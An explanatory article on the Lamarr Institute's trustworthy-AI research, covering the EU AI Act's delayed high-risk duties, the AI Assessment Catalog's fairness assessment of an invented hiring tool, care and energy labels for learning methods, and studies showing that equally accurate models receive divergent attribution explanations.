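# Trustworthy and explainable AI research at the Lamarr Institute

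## The institute, European rules and the AI Assessment Catalog

The Lamarr Institute for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence is a publicly funded research centre in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. One of its research areas is trustworthy AI, meaning AI that its makers can show meets stated requirements such as fairness, transparency, reliability, security and data protection. Researchers in this area look for ways to explain, test and certify machine learning models.

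Showing this is harder for machine learning than for ordinary software. A programmer writes the rules of a payroll program, and a tester can check the program against them. In machine learning, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters, often millions of them, until the model's outputs fit the training examples. The result is a rule that nobody wrote and that even experts often find hard to understand.

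The Lamarr Institute consists of TU Dortmund University, the University of Bonn and two institutes of Fraunhofer, Germany's large organisation for applied research. Fraunhofer IAIS in Sankt Augustin works on intelligent analysis and information systems, and Fraunhofer IML in Dortmund works on logistics. The institute grew out of the Competence Center Machine Learning Rhine-Ruhr (ML2R), a project with temporary funding. According to the institute, the federal research ministry and the state gave it permanent funding after an international panel had evaluated ML2R.

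The Lamarr Institute's programme page, *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, lists Jakob Rehof, a computer science professor at TU Dortmund, as the area's contact. The area's ultimate goal is a certification process that runs entirely on metadata, meaning descriptions of a learning method's characteristics. The process would use these descriptions to choose and run its tests. Certification is a formal statement, based on tests or assessment, that a method or system has certain properties. Care labels, which test a method against its own theory, are a step towards this goal.

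Other parts of the programme are closer to existing practice. Researchers want explanations to suit the person who receives them, for instance through visualisation or plain documentation. They also want systems that can be verified, which is easier when developers build expert knowledge or simulation results into the model. They test whether a model still works when they disturb its inputs or deliberately attack it. The institute calls turning mathematical proofs into test procedures "a challenge for future research", so the metadata-driven process is still a goal. In *Area Presentation*, Rehof (2025) added legal, philosophical and ethical questions to the list, along with applications in physics, engineering and the life sciences.

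### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

Regulation gives this research much of its urgency. The EU's 2024 AI Act sets duties according to the risk of a system's use. It bans some practices, places heavy duties on high-risk systems, and places lighter disclosure duties on systems such as chatbots. All other systems stay unregulated. These made up an estimated 85% of AI systems when the European Commission prepared its proposal, according to the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

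A system can count as high-risk if it serves one of the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas including employment and education. It can also count if it is part of a product covered by the European safety laws listed in Annex I, as with AI in robot-assisted surgery. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives software that sorts CVs for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use, and this is the running example below.

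The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. It must run a risk management system, keep logs, govern the quality of its data, and make human oversight possible. It must also draw up the technical documentation before the system reaches the market, register the system in an EU database, and supply instructions for use. *High-risk AI systems*, a summary by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that risk management continues throughout the system's life.

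The most technical of these duties for the research area concerns accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 15* obliges providers to reach an "appropriate level" of all three and to declare the accuracy metrics in the instructions. Where appropriate, they must take measures against data poisoning (tampering with the training data) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make the model fail). The article gives no figures for these requirements and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

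These duties do not apply yet either. They were to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which dates from 8 July 2026 and came into force on 27 July. The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The lawmakers said they changed the dates because the technical standards and the national authorities were late.

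As of December 2026, a company selling CV-sorting software in Europe faces no high-risk duties under the Act. Other parts of the Act are already in effect. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* puts the first bans in February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025, and the transparency rules and the start of enforcement in August 2026. New bans on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material followed on 2 December 2026. The amending regulation also clarifies a grace period, under which a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the cut-off date may keep selling the same type and model without further certification, as long as the design stays the same.

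The missing standards matter more for testing than the dates do. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and a provider who follows it is legally presumed to comply. The Commission asked for the high-risk standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and then the extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026. One standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI, came out that month, and the rest are still in development. Anyone who wants to test a hiring tool against the Act today therefore has the law's general requirements but almost none of the official specifications for checking them.

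### The AI Assessment Catalog

In 2021, researchers at Fraunhofer IAIS and the University of Bonn judged that the Commission's draft left "a wide margin of discretion" in its technical requirements, and they wrote a handbook to fill this gap. The German version appeared in July 2021. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is the English version, better known by its subtitle, the AI Assessment Catalog. The handbook predates the institute in its present form, so the credit belongs to those two institutions. It is still closely linked to the research area, because both institutions are founding partners of the institute and Maximilian Poretschkin leads a group whose work the area presents as its own.

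The catalogue is a guide to assessing AI applications. An assessment is a structured examination of one application against stated criteria, usually based on documented evidence. Developers can use the catalogue to build an application and document the evidence, and assessors can use that documentation to judge the application and plan deeper tests. The catalogue is about 160 pages long and sorts an application's risks into six dimensions, adapted from the ethics guidelines of an EU expert group. Each dimension is divided into risk areas, and most of the field's vocabulary fits into this scheme.

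Fairness, the first dimension, concerns whether an application treats people or groups unequally without justification. Unfair treatment often starts with data bias, which means properties of the training data that can make a model work better or worse for different groups. Model bias is unequal or stereotyped treatment in the trained model's outputs. Autonomy and control, the second dimension, covers how people and the machine divide the work and whether users know enough to step in.

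Transparency is the degree to which people can understand what an application does and why. The catalogue divides it by audience. A rejected applicant needs a reason in plain language, an engineer needs access to the model's workings, and an auditor needs records detailed enough to reconstruct what happened.

The catalogue's reliability dimension covers robustness and uncertainty as well as performance on ordinary cases. A model can be accurate on average and still do badly on the first two. Robustness is the degree to which a model's output stays correct when its input is disturbed, by accident or on purpose. The catalogue's example is a self-driving car that overlooks a pedestrian because of noise in the camera image. An uncertainty estimate is a number a model gives with its prediction to indicate how wrong that prediction may be. If a model attaches 90% confidence to 1,000 predictions,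 about 900 of them should be right. If only 600 are, the estimate is misleading.

Of the two remaining dimensions, safety and security covers physical harm, tampering and outages, and data protection covers business secrets and personal data. Five of the six dimensions include a risk area for "control of dynamics", because an application that passes an assessment may later drift as its data or surroundings change.

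The assessment of each dimension follows a fixed order, starting with a protection requirements analysis, which estimates how much harm would result if the application fell short. A risk analysis for each risk area then sets objectives. The developer next picks criteria, preferably numbers with a threshold, to show whether the application has met those objectives, and then documents measures in four groups: data, AI component, embedding and operation. Each risk area ends with an overall assessment, which contains an argument that the measures have met the objectives.

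Thresholds should be higher when more is at stake. Poretschkin and colleagues illustrate this with the BLEU score, which measures how closely a machine translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. The German standardisation roadmap for AI recommends a score of at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. Few other areas have agreed thresholds. The catalogue lists established metrics for each dimension but leaves the metric and threshold to be chosen case by case.

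### A hiring tool in the fairness dimension

The catalogue repeatedly uses job screening as an example, though the tool and figures below are invented. Suppose a company sells software that reads applications and recommends whom to interview.

Before any dimension is assessed, the AI profile describes what the tool does, where it will run and where its boundary lies. The model is the part that learned from data, here a function that turns an application into a score. The AI component is the model together with the steps directly before and after it, such as extracting text from a PDF and turning scores into a ranking. The embedding is the conventional software around the component, here the recruiter's screen, the database and a check that catches unreadable files. The assessment covers all of these together, because a score that is harmless by itself can still harm applicants if the screen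 hides everyone below rank fifty. The employer's payroll system is outside the tool's boundary.

The protection requirements are high because a biased tool can shut people out of work and ruin the reputation of the employer who uses it. In the risk analysis, the developer asks which groups the tool could harm and how. If the model was trained on ten years of hiring decisions by recruiters who preferred men, it has probably learned that preference. The objective might then be that the tool gives women and men the same chance of an invitation.

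That sentence is not yet a criterion, because "the same chance" has more than one meaning. Suppose a test run gives these results:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified applicants | 150 | 60 |
| Invited | 120 | 48 |
| Qualified and invited | 105 | 42 |

One common criterion, demographic parity, compares the share of all applicants who get an invitation:

P(invited | man) = P(invited | woman)

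The tool fails it, with 20% for men (120 of 600) and 12% for women (48 of 400). Another criterion, equal opportunity, looks only at qualified applicants:

P(invited | qualified, man) = P(invited | qualified, woman)

The tool meets this standard exactly, with 70% in both groups (105 of 150 and 42 of 60), but it is unfair by the other. No calculation can settle which standard is right for hiring, so Poretschkin and colleagues want developers to choose and justify the metric case by case.

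The second criterion also depends on who decided that an applicant was "qualified". If that label comes from the old recruiters' judgements, it may reflect their prejudice, and the perfect score proves little. The sample may also be too small. A developer might set a threshold of five percentage points for the gap between the groups. With only 60 qualified women and 150 qualified men in the test, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 14 points. The test would need roughly seven and a half times as many qualified applicants before a measured gap of zero could support the claim that the true gap is within the threshold.

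The measures come next. Under data, the developer could check how many women the training set contains and have people re-label a sample of old applications without seeing names. Later Lamarr work includes a pipeline that finds and removes such bias in free text. For the AI component, the developer could remove inputs that stand in for gender, such as membership of a women's sports club, then retrain and test again. In the embedding, the screen could show the recruiter the reasons for a low score and make the score easy to overrule. In operation, the employer could log invitations by group and repeat the test every few months.

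The overall assessment combines these in a written argument, and an assessor can challenge its metric, labels, sample or measures. The dimension's second risk area, control of dynamics, covers changes over time. If the company retrains the tool on invitations that the tool itself recommended, a small bias can grow with each round of training. Article 15 of the Act requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce such feedback loops as far as possible.

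A cross-dimensional assessment follows the assessment of all six dimensions, because improving one can worsen another. In this example, fairness and data protection conflict when the employer wants to check for discrimination by ethnic origin, since it then has to process sensitive data that privacy law protects. The Act originally gave only providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for such processing. The 2026 amendment eased the conflict by extending that basis to organisations that use those systems and to providers of other AI. The processing must be strictly necessary, and synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate for the purpose. Nobody else may have access to the data, and it must be deleted once the bias is corrected.

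The catalogue assumes that each application has one AI component. An assessor can examine several components separately, but the catalogue does not address how they interact. It therefore only partly covers some hiring products, such as those in which one model reads the CV, a second summarises it and a third ranks the summaries.

### Is it usable, and does it create trust?

Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues (2023), most of them at other Fraunhofer institutes and the University of Stuttgart, called the catalogue the most comprehensive guideline for trustworthy AI they knew of, but found that its size "can be cumbersome for practitioners". The catalogue also lists measures on data separately under each of its six dimensions, so a developer checking the training data has to consult all six. In *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, they proposed four short documents that follow the order of development,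 one each for the use case, the data, the model and its operation.

This judgement comes from specialists who had interviewed certification bodies and developers, not from a survey of the catalogue's users. Arranging the material by dimension also has an advantage. Someone who must argue that a hiring tool is fair needs all the evidence on fairness in one place, whether it concerns the data, the model or the recruiter's screen. This layout suits an assessor at the end of a project, while the other suits a developer in the middle of one. Andreas Pinkwart, a former economics minister of the state, wrote in the catalogue's foreword that IAIS scientists had successfully applied it in first pilot assessments with companies. The foreword gives no results from these pilots, so it is weak evidence that the method is manageable and no evidence that the assessed systems became fairer.

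A deeper objection is that conformity with rules may not amount to trust. The Commission presents the high-risk requirements as a way to make systems "safe and trustworthy", but a critical legal analysis, *The European Union's AI Act*, argues that many of the key provisions hand critical regulatory tasks to the AI providers themselves, without adequate oversight or effective means of redress. Among the uses in Annex III, the 2026 amendment foresees outside assessment bodies only for biometric systems, so the company that sells the hiring tool will also declare it compliant, and can choose whichever fairness measure its product passes, demographic parity or equal opportunity.

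Poretschkin and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that unbiased, expert assessment has built trust in other fields, and they wrote the catalogue so that independent assessors could work from the provider's documentation. If a provider has to write down why it chose one metric over another, an outsider can contest that choice. But this helps only if an outsider reads the documentation, and the Act does not require an outside review before a hiring tool is sold. National authorities can investigate afterwards.

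Brajovic and colleagues polled employees whose work AI systems were about to change. A certificate does not provide what these employees mainly wanted, which was to take part in the development, so that they could convince themselves that the system worked, and to get understandable reasons for its decisions.

The institute has also begun to teach researchers about who answers for a wrong decision, a question that goes beyond testing. On 27 November 2026 Germany's six publicly supported AI competence centres, including Lamarr, completed a joint course called "Responsible AI". Winter (2026) reports in *German AI Centers Jointly Train Researchers in Responsible AI* that more than 40 doctoral candidates and researchers received the certificate, and that computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers taught in mixed teams. Eva Schmidt, a philosopher at TU Dortmund and a member of the Trustworthy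 AI area, opened the course with a keynote on the "human in the loop", the person who keeps final oversight of a system. Schmidt separated responsibility for past errors from the duty to prevent future ones. A recruiter who approves the tool's ranking with a click may bear responsibility for past errors without having had any real means to prevent future ones. The centres plan to run the course every year.

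## Care labels: testing a method against its own theory

The AI Assessment Catalog examines one application at a time, and somebody has to read the evidence. Care labels are for people who will never read such evidence. *Yes we care!* (Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues, 2022) describes labels for customers who want to use a learned model as they use a washing machine, with guaranteed properties and no need to study it. Katharina Morik, a computer scientist at TU Dortmund, and her colleagues there and at Fraunhofer IAIS designed the label as a small graphic inspired by textile care symbols and the EU energy label. It rates a learning method and records whether a given piece of software behaves as the method's theory predicts.

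The upper half of the label rates the method's theoretical properties from A (best) to D (worst) in five categories. Expressivity covers the range of useful outputs, including whether the method provides an uncertainty estimate. Usability drops when users have to tune many settings. Reliability depends on how firmly mathematical proofs back the results. The runtime and memory ratings reflect how quickly the method's use of each grows with the size of the problem. Experts check yes-or-no criteria for each category, such as whether the method gives theoretically exact results. An A means the method meets all or most of the criteria that apply, and a D means it meets very few or none, or has serious drawbacks.

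The lower half of the label describes one implementation on one computer. Morik and colleagues compare implementations to refrigerator brands, which all keep food cool but differ in noise and power use. The lower half shows measured runtime, memory and energy, and has room for three check marks. Each mark stands for a passed bound check, a software test of whether the program meets a limit or guarantee from the theory. These tests are useful because a fast algorithm can run slowly if it is coded badly, and many popular machine learning programs contain severe bugs.

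The label omits accuracy by design, although most buyers would look for it first. Accuracy depends on the data, and according to the "no free lunch" theorem no single method does well on all problems. A method that sorts CVs well for one employer may do badly for another, so a general grade for accuracy would mislead both. For the same reason, a care label cannot show whether a hiring tool treats women and men equally, which requires an assessment of the tool itself.

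### Markov random fields, exact and approximate

Morik and colleagues tried out the label on Markov random fields, which model the dependencies among many uncertain quantities. Their uses include diagnosing disease and filling gaps in satellite images.

Imagine a grid of towns, each of which is either wet or dry today. For every pair of neighbouring towns the model has a factor, a number that is larger for more plausible combinations. The probability of a complete weather map x is the product of all its factors, divided by a constant Z:

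P(x) = (1/Z) · ∏ ψ_C(x_C)

Here C runs over the groups of directly connected towns, and ψ_C is the factor for group C. Z is the sum of these products over all possible maps, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. A 14 by 14 grid has 196 towns and therefore 2^196 possible maps, or about 10^59. That is too many terms to compute Z by adding them one by one, so users need a more efficient algorithm for inference, which means answering questions such as how likely rain is in one particular town.

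The junction tree algorithm gives exact answers. It groups the towns into overlapping clusters that form a tree, so information can pass between clusters without looping. But it has to handle every combination of wet and dry within a cluster. On the 14 by 14 grid, the largest cluster contains at least 15 towns, so there are at least 2^15, or 32,768, combinations. Adding one row and one column to the grid doubles that number.

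Loopy belief propagation is the alternative that takes less computation. It leaves the grid as it is and keeps updating each town's probability from the latest values of its neighbours until the numbers settle. But evidence can travel round a loop and return to where it started, and the algorithm then counts it again. In an invented example, four towns form a square. The factor for two neighbours is 9 if they have the same weather and 1 if they differ, and a report makes rain in the first town twice as plausible as dry weather. The exact probability of rain there is 67%, but loopy belief propagation settles at 82%.

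Ten experts rated the model and each component by majority vote, with ties going in the method's favour. The components are the inference algorithm, the loss function (which measures how badly the model fits the data) and the optimiser (which improves the fit). The method as a whole normally gets the worst of these ratings.

| Category | Junction tree | Loopy belief propagation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
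| Expressivity | A | A | The model outputs probabilities and can generate new data |
| Usability | B | C | Users must supply the graph, and the approximate algorithm also needs a stopping rule |
| Reliability | A | D | One algorithm is exact, the other has no general limit on its error |
| Runtime | D | B | Exponential growth against at most quadratic growth |
| Memory | D | B | The approximate algorithm earns an A by itself, but the model's own B prevails |

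### Checking the software

For the lower half of the label, Morik and colleagues tested pxpy, a Python library that contains both algorithms. They chose a model's parameters and drew artificial data from it, so they could check the library's answers against the true model.

They ran two reliability checks. In the distribution recovery check, the program receives the true parameters and calculates the probabilities for each part of the graph. The check compares these with the correct probabilities using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of difference that is zero for identical distributions. The program passes if the largest divergence stays below a threshold. In the convergence check, the program receives only the graph and the data and has to learn the parameters. It passes if the gradient, which shows how much the fit could still improve, shrinks almost to zero.

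The exact method passed both checks. The approximate one failed on most data sets, so it did not get the reliability mark. This fits its D for reliability and suggests that the checks can detect a real weakness. The exact method's pass on the first check is weaker evidence. A companion paper, *The Care Label Concept* (Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues, 2021), calculated the "correct" probabilities with the junction tree algorithm, so this check compares the algorithm with itself. It would expose a bug only if a separate program supplied the reference values.

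For the runtime and memory checks, the researchers ran both algorithms on grids from 2 by 2 to 15 by 15 and tested which of several curves, such as linear, quadratic and exponential, best fitted the measurements. Runtime and memory use grew as theory predicts for both algorithms, so each received both marks. A good fit on small grids cannot prove what happens on large ones, but the checks would reveal a program whose runtime or memory use is already growing too fast.

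The label also lists the resources each method used on the 14 by 14 grid. The exact method took 9.86 seconds, 157 megabytes of memory and 416.88 watt-seconds of energy. The approximate method took about 600 microseconds, 77 megabytes and 20.63 milliwatt-seconds, making it roughly 16,000 times as fast with about a 20,000th of the energy use. Many users would wait ten seconds for an exact answer, but on a 30 by 30 grid the largest cluster would have more than two billion combinations. Users could not predict this from the measured figures, but the D for runtime is a warning.

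### Labels for deep neural networks

Markov random fields are a favourable case because statisticians have studied their theory for decades. Deep neural networks, the technology behind most current AI, offer far fewer guarantees to check. Morik and colleagues found in 2021 that the known general bounds do not distinguish between types of network, and that calculating such properties takes too much computing to be practical. The companion paper therefore labels individual trained models, with grades based on published figures and measurements. The label includes accuracy again because each grade now refers to one model on one data set.

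The researchers compared four image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and put them through three robustness tests:

- **Corruption:** The test degrades the images at several levels of severity and measures how much the error rate rises, relative to a baseline model.
- **Perturbation:** The test shows the model sequences of slightly changing frames. The flip rate is the share of frames that the model classifies differently from the frame before.
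- **Noise:** An attack algorithm calculates tiny changes designed to mislead the model. The test searches for the largest change that leaves accuracy almost intact.

MobileNetV3-Large, a network for mobile phones, did better than the older ResNet-18 on all three robustness measures. Its relative corruption error was 0.94 against 1.02, its flip rate was 7% against 8%, and it withstood about four times as much adversarial noise. Morik and colleagues gave MobileNetV3-Large As and Bs for robustness, and ResNet-18 Cs and Ds.

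These letter grades exaggerate small differences because they depend only on a model's rank among the four. One percentage point in the flip rate can separate an A from a C, and adding a fifth model could change the grades. The ratings also cannot support Morik and colleagues' conclusion that deep networks should not be used in safety-critical areas, since some model ranks last even if all of them are safe. That conclusion would need a fixed limit on how many errors are acceptable.

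The runtime measurements are a stronger argument for the label. MobileNetV3-Large needs about an eighth as many calculations per image as ResNet-18, but it took only 11% less time on an ordinary processor. AlexNet, the oldest of the four, needs three times as many calculations as MobileNetV3-Large but took less than 40% as long. Anyone who used published specifications to choose the fastest model for that computer would have picked the wrong one.

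### Fischer's labels without theory

Raphael Fischer, a co-author of both papers, later dropped the theoretical half. In his TU Dortmund dissertation, *Advancing the Sustainability of Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he explains that the number of methods and possible components makes a complete database of theory hardly feasible. Since the leading public generative models are all deep networks, he also considers comparing their theoretical properties "somewhat irrelevant". His 2022 energy label instead weighs predictive quality against resource use, and a later version adds other measurable properties.

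The newer labels combine everything into one grade. The software first scales each property against the results of other models on the same hardware and task. It then calculates an average, using weights that users can set, and converts it into a letter. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) uses two such labels for image classifiers. MobileNetV3-Small received an A with 63% accuracy and 0.61 watt-seconds, while EfficientNetB4 received a C with 81% accuracy and 1.64 watt-seconds. The top grade suits a buyer who wants to save energy, but it could badly mislead one who does not look at the weights, because the model misclassifies more than a third of the images.

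The researchers showed these labels to 16 practitioners, from a student to the head of an AI start-up. The interviewees liked the quick overview and thought the labels could help in comparing models and talking to customers, but many misread the details. In a preprint of the study, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) counted 18 comments showing confusion about robustness and 15 about accuracy. One person thought robustness meant that a model rarely hallucinates. Nearly half of the interviewees worried that a labelling authority might be biased or open to manipulation, and the group did not agree on who should issue the labels.

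Interviewees had hardly mentioned energy before seeing the labels, but afterwards they mentioned it as often as accuracy. Fischer and colleagues interpret this as a nudge towards sustainability. But the interviewers had just asked interviewees to rate the properties on the label, including energy. The sample was also small and friendly, with volunteers from mailing lists and social media, including five former colleagues of the researchers. The Lamarr Institute's own summary, *AI Labels*, calls for a larger quantitative study.

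The energy figures can be wrong. In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) compared common estimation software with physical measurements in hundreds of experiments and found errors of up to 40%. An error of that size could easily reverse the order of two similar models, though it would not reverse the order of the two classifiers above, whose energy use differs by a factor of 2.7.

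Fischer has also used these scores to choose models before training. He and Amal Saadallah developed *AutoXPCR* (2023) for forecasting tasks such as predicting next month's sales. It learns from earlier experiments how a model's error, complexity and resource use depend on the characteristics of a data set, and predicts all three for new data. According to the dissertation, users who train only its top two suggestions usually reach at least 80% of the best possible combined score. Fischer later extended the approach to 200 data sets in table form and four types of computer. This version came close to the accuracy of established automated tools and used far less energy. However, some of its predictions were far off, and it recommended the generally strongest methods too often.

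Another energy label, the AI Energy Score on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, rates models by the energy they use to produce outputs. Still, *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026), a study of energy disclosure, found no standard label in common industry use and no empirical evidence that such labels work.

### Who writes the tests?

The original care label is hard to scale, a problem that Fischer's version mostly avoids. Experts have to enter the criteria and ratings for every method and component by hand, and then somebody has to program the checks. Fischer expects that this work would take a larger research group or a whole community.

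The checks also prove less than a green mark suggests. They use data from artificial models with a known graph, but in real use the graph is usually unknown and the user has to guess or estimate it. The results also depend on the chosen thresholds. The companion paper accepts a divergence of up to 0.01, and the approximate method might have passed on more data sets with a looser limit. Customers see only the mark, so they cannot tell whether 0.01 is strict enough for a medical diagnosis.

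Morik and colleagues acknowledge that scale is a pressing problem. To address it, they propose that software generate the tests from the proofs and experiments in scientific papers, though they describe this as a very long-term goal.

AI agents can now write property-based tests, which work much like bound checks. In property-based testing, a programmer states a rule that must hold for every valid input, such as that decoding an encoded text returns the original, and the computer tries many inputs in search of a counterexample. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) describes an agent that studies Python code, proposes rules that the code is meant to obey, and writes the tests. *PBT-Bench* (2026) measures how well agents can derive such tests from a library's documentation, and *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) starts from code specifications.

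These systems could make bound checks much easier to write, but they start from what developers have written about their code, whereas the rule for a care label would have to come from a theorem. Someone, or some future agent, would need to turn the theorem's assumptions into suitable test data and decide how large a deviation is acceptable. This would help little with deep networks until there are more theorems to base tests on.

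## Explanations, uncertainty estimates and robustness

Researchers have few theorems about deep networks to rely on, so they mostly examine the networks after training. Attribution methods, a common tool, explain a prediction by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it.

Suppose two invented models rate job applicants by experience E and a test result T, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Each recommends an interview when the rating exceeds 0.5:

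Model A: rating = 0.6·E + 0.1·T

Model B: rating = 0.1·E + 0.6·T

Both models give an applicant with top marks for experience and the test a rating of 0.7, which is enough for an interview. A simple attribution method sets each feature to zero in turn and records how far the rating falls. For model A, the scores are 0.6 for experience and 0.1 for the test, and for model B they are the reverse. If experienced applicants nearly always do well in the test and inexperienced ones badly, the two models will make almost the same decisions and be about equally accurate. However, only model A would invite an experienced applicant who fails the test.

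Equally accurate models can account for the same data in different ways. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Under the AI Assessment Catalog, rejected applicants should receive reasons in plain language, but those reasons may change when an employer replaces one model with an equally accurate one.

### Equally accurate models, different explanations

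In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023), Müller, Toborek and colleagues measured the effect on explanations in 270 small neural networks. Earlier evidence of it was mostly anecdotal. Five of the six authors list the Lamarr Institute as an affiliation, alongside the University of Bonn, TU Dortmund or Fraunhofer IAIS. The sixth, Pascal Welke, was at TU Wien.

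The researchers trained 100 networks on each of three tables of measurements and 20 on a collection of news texts. All networks for a data set had the same design and saw the same data in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting weights. The study kept those within 5% of the best model's accuracy:

| Data set | Task | Models kept | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Sort news texts by topic | 20 | 91% |
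| Dry Bean | Tell seven kinds of bean apart by 16 features | 99 | 89% |
| Breast Cancer | Classify tumours by 30 features | 100 | 95% |
| Ionosphere | Classify radar signals by 34 features | 51 | 86% |

The models' predicted probabilities were also nearly identical. On a scale from 0 (the same) to 1, the average distance between two models' predictions was about 0.03 or less on every data set.

Müller and colleagues applied five attribution methods to these models. Three use the gradient, which measures how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in each feature. Vanilla Gradient uses it directly, SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the input, and Integrated Gradients adds it up along a path from an all-zero input to the actual input. KernelSHAP and LIME change many features at once, record the outputs, and fit a simple model whose coefficients become the attribution scores.

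These methods can give conflicting results even on a single model. A third hiring model could rate applicants by E + T, capped at 1, so that strength in either area is enough. For the applicant with top marks in both, a tiny change in either feature leaves the rating at 1, so the gradient is zero for both. KernelSHAP approximates how much each feature adds on average, with and without the other present, and gives each a score of 0.5. Both results are valid because the methods measure different things.

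The study first checked numerical stability, meaning whether a method gives the same explanation when it is run twice on the same model and input. All the methods except Vanilla Gradient approximate their scores, and the user chooses how many samples or steps they use. The researchers considered a setting sufficient for a model unless the next larger one at least halved the variation. Captum, a widely used software library, defaults to 25 samples for KernelSHAP, which was too few for every model. On the Breast Cancer dataset, the average distance between repeated explanations was about 83,000 with 25 samples and 0.45 with 50.

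The sufficient setting also varied between models, by a factor of up to three for SmoothGrad and up to twelve overall. The largest variation was for Integrated Gradients on AG News, where one model needed 25 steps and two needed 300, the largest number tested. Sixteen of the other seventeen models needed 100. A developer can avoid most of this problem by choosing a high setting, which uses more computation, but an assessor who sees only the finished explanation cannot tell whether the setting was high enough.

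The researchers then compared different models using the same attribution method, which they call solution diversity. They averaged the difference between two models' explanations over all inputs x on which both models predicted the same class:

D = (1/|X|) · Σ d(φ(f_a, x), φ(f_b, x))

Here f_a and f_b are the models, φ is the attribution method, X is the set of inputs, and d is a measure of difference. Two of the four measures use the overlap between the highest-scoring features, and one of these also requires matching signs. The other two use the Euclidean distance between the scores, with or without their signs.

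The choice of measure matters even in the invented example. Models A and B have different top features, and their scores are 0.71 apart. If one model scored two features 0.36 and 0.34 and another scored them 0.34 and 0.36, their top features would also differ, but their scores would be only 0.03 apart. An overlap measure that considers only the top feature treats both cases as complete disagreement.

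In the experiments, explanations varied widely between models for most combinations of method and measure. The overlap and distance measures usually gave very different results, and which of them showed more disagreement depended on the data set and the method. Müller and colleagues warn against using one model's explanation for another, however similarly the two perform. For users who need some consistency when a model is updated, they consider KernelSHAP and LIME the best option, despite the computation these methods require.

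The last comparison examined the disagreement problem, in which different methods explain the same model differently. For each model, the researchers ranked the ten possible pairs of methods from most to least similar. They compared these rankings between models using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 for the overlap measures and from 0.69 to 0.95 for the distance measures.

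Those averages overstate the agreement because they include only statistically significant correlations. With ten items to rank, a positive correlation must reach about 0.51 to be significant, so an average of 0.57 is close to the minimum. How similar two methods appear also depends on the measure. Vanilla Gradient and Integrated Gradients were the second most similar pair by Euclidean distance on all three tables of measurements, but the least similar by overlap for about half the models on Dry Bean and Breast Cancer.

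### Are the explanations faithful?

The 2023 study could not show whether two models worked differently or whether the attribution methods described them wrongly. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's internal reasoning, and plausibility as how convincing people find it. One test of faithfulness gives the model only the passages an explanation highlights, and another removes those passages. If the explanation is faithful, the model should do nearly as well on the highlighted passages alone and much worse without them.

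Later work outside the institute found similar disagreement in a more realistic task. In *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), Spieker, Betten and colleagues at Simula Research Laboratory in Norway and Université Paris-Saclay trained models to work out which object in a traffic scene had caused a driver's action. They then compared how models that performed equally well ranked the importance of more than 40 features. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement averaged 0.32 among 100 tree-based models and 0.07 among 32 neural networks, for which random rankings would average about 0.03.

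In the follow-up *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) checked whether such disagreement reflects the models themselves. They kept the best of 85 models for each of two tasks, 16 for predicting house prices and 27 for rating wines, then shifted one feature at a time and recorded how the prediction changed. On the housing data, shifting the feature with the highest score changed the prediction more than shifting the one with the lowest in 94% of cases, both for LIME and for SHAP, the family that includes KernelSHAP. On the wine data, the figures were 80% for LIME and 74% for SHAP.

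The results were much worse for pairs of models with different top features. If their explanations are faithful, each model should react more strongly to its own top feature than the other model does. With SHAP, 76% of these comparisons failed on the housing data and 66% on the wine data, close to what random scores would produce. The researchers conclude that the explanations often differ because of the explainer, not the models. But only 10 to 12% of all comparisons involved different top features, and both data sets are small tables.

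An explanation can also fail the test even if it is correct by its own definition. Under the either-or hiring model, a small change in experience does not change the output for the applicant with top marks, although SHAP rightly gives experience a score of 0.5. Spieker and colleagues therefore treat a failed test as a reason to investigate further.

Institute members have studied the plausibility of explanations in medical coding, where software assigns standard diagnosis codes to patient records, partly for billing. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny et al., 2025) compared the words that two models highlighted with the evidence professional coders had marked in 61 hospital discharge summaries. All five authors work at Fraunhofer IAIS, and Katharina Beckh and Sujan Sai Gannamaneni also belong to the Lamarr Institute.

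The better model, trained on marked evidence, highlighted at least one correct word or word fragment in roughly 80% of 586 cases. This is a lenient standard, and exact matches were much rarer, but two authors judged that about half of the highlights with no match still meant the same as the coders' evidence. The 586 cases include 212 in which the model had not predicted the code. They exclude codes it predicted wrongly, although a hospital would see the explanations for those.

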